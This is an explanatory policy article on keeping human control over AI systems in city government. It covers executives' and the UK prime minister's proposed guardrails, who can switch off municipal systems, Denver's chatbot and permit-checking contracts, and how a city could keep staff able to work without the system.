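Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said earlier that month that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for "all agency and control and voice in the future" was a terrible sales pitch. In the week OpenAI signed its agreements in Abu Dhabi, he told The National that human control of AI should not be open to debate. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Nash reports in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to 'Surrender Human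 Free Will'* that Wang also found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than people. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. All three companies sell automation, so each has a commercial reason to reassure the public.

The three executives disagree less than the headlines suggest, since all of them reject government by AI and all are building systems that do more work without people. City administration falls between government and that kind of work. Deciding whether a household qualifies for a benefit is a task, like designing a drug, but it also exercises public power over that household. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* summarises Amodei's suggestion that governments, society, companies and individuals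 should share decisions about AI's autonomy. That suggestion leaves open where the line between work and government should be.

Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, proposed a firmer principle on 30 November, that humans must always keep control of AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails" he wants the G20 to adopt in 2027 as a "Manchester Compact". The first is that AI does what people want, and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others cover openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and public benefit.

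Burnham was responding to a letter from the AI Security Institute, which warned that current safety techniques might not be adequate for much more capable systems. He was most worried about AI that builds better AI without human direction. US President Donald Trump has rejected international guardrails and wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

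Burnham's principle doesn't specify whether a person must approve every parking fine. A council could let the system issue fines on its own and still satisfy the first guardrail, as long as the council could detect a serious fault and stop the system.

### Who can switch the system off?

Several people can usually stop a city's system, though their powers differ from place to place.

| Who | How they can stop it | What limits them |
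| --- | --- | --- |
| Council | Refuse the money, or repeal the ordinance that allows it | Meets on a timetable and may hear of a fault late |
| Mayor or city manager | Order staff to stop using it | May have promised voters that it works |
| Court | Forbid its use in a case brought by someone affected | Needs a claimant, and often takes years |
| Auditor | Publish the fault and recommend a suspension | Usually can't order anything |
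| Contract manager | Cut off access, or enforce a term of the contract | Works for the office that bought it |

Mayor Mamdani ended New York's MyCity chatbot, and a senior city official stopped Amsterdam's Smart Check. In Los Angeles, the police let a contract lapse after the inspector general reviewed number-plate readers, so an auditor who can only make recommendations may still have an effect.

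The people who can stop a faulty system fastest are the least independent. A contract manager could cut it off in minutes but would embarrass their own department by doing so, while a judge doesn't have that worry but may take four years. A city could address this by letting any of several officials, including the auditor, pause a system for a few days, and requiring the council's approval to keep it off for longer. Some pauses would be needless, and for ambulance dispatch even an hour could be dangerous. The power would work better if officials could pause just one part of a system, such as penalties, and leave payments running.

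Stopping an agent also takes some preparation. It may have sent a closure notice but not yet told the inspector, so somebody needs a list of its unfinished tasks. According to PYMNTS, more than half of US federal agencies plan to try AI agents, but fewer than a third have a documented procedure for shutting such systems down.

Contracts that expire give a council a regular chance to reject a system. In 2026 Denver's council voted 9–3 against a five-year, $3.9 million extension for Sunny, a chatbot that answers residents' questions and takes reports of potholes. The mayor's office said Sunny had a satisfaction rating of about 90% and handled 72 languages. Paul Kashmann, one of the councillors who voted no, told Denver7 that he saw no benefit in replacing people who need to earn a living. Elected councillors are entitled to reject an accurate system for a reason like that, unrelated to its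 mistakes, and a rule requiring them to defer to accurate systems would take that choice away.

The same council had approved CivCheck in March. Sarah Parady, a councillor, asked for a review after a year to see whether the tool was working as promised, according to Denverite's *Denver hopes $4.6M for artificial intelligence will fix delays and complaints* (2026). Her request would have had more force if the contract had ended after a year unless the council renewed it.

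### Could the city manage without it?

The power to switch a system off is little use if the city can't work without it. Denver warned that if Sunny became unavailable, it would expect 40% more calls to 311, its service line, and longer waits. The waits could grow much faster than the calls. If agents are busy 70% of the time, 40% more calls would keep them busy 98% of the time. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one agent, the average wait would be about 21 times as long. The real increase would probably be smaller, because many callers would give up or use the website instead. Denver planned to hire and train three more agents by the following summer, but Sunny's contract was due to end in October.

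Losing CivCheck would be easier, at least for now. The city gets nearly 1,000 permit applications a month, and Peek said similar tools had cut the first check of an application from about 30 minutes to under 10. Going back to checking by hand would take about 330 extra hours a month, or between two and three full-time staff. But the planning department's budgeted posts fell from 310 in 2025 to 251 in 2026. Denver made those cuts because of a budget deficit, not CivCheck. But if the tool works well, the city will have little reason to restore the posts, and each further cut would make it harder to return to manual checks.

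In the imaginary city, if an official needs an hour to decide a case from scratch, 100,000 decisions a year would take 59 officials. If the city had kept only ten, to review the system's work, they could decide 17,000 a year. After one month without the system, about 6,900 cases would be waiting. A council that discovered a serious fault might well leave the system running, because it would prefer known errors to no decisions at all.

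An opinion piece in The Conversation calls autonomy a zero-sum game, in which people lose whatever autonomy a city's AI gains. That seems too strong unless the city could no longer go back to being run by its own staff within a week.

The city also doesn't always choose when to shut the system down. In November 2026 the British government took some Department for Work and Pensions services offline because of a cyberattack.

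Keeping all 59 officials on standby would waste most of the savings, but the city can prepare in cheaper ways. It can put ambulances and benefits first and extend the deadlines for parking fines and most permits. It can require existing benefits to continue until a person has looked at the case. It can also keep the last version of the system that passed its tests, or a simple hand-coded program for routine applications, though neither helps if the fault is in the records.

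Officials could also decide 2,000 randomly chosen cases a year entirely by hand. This would take a little more than one full-time post and give the city an independent estimate of the system's accuracy. It would also keep a few people in practice, and they could train others if the system were suspended for a long time. The city could then switch off one department's system for a day, when there is no crisis, and count how many cases the staff get through.
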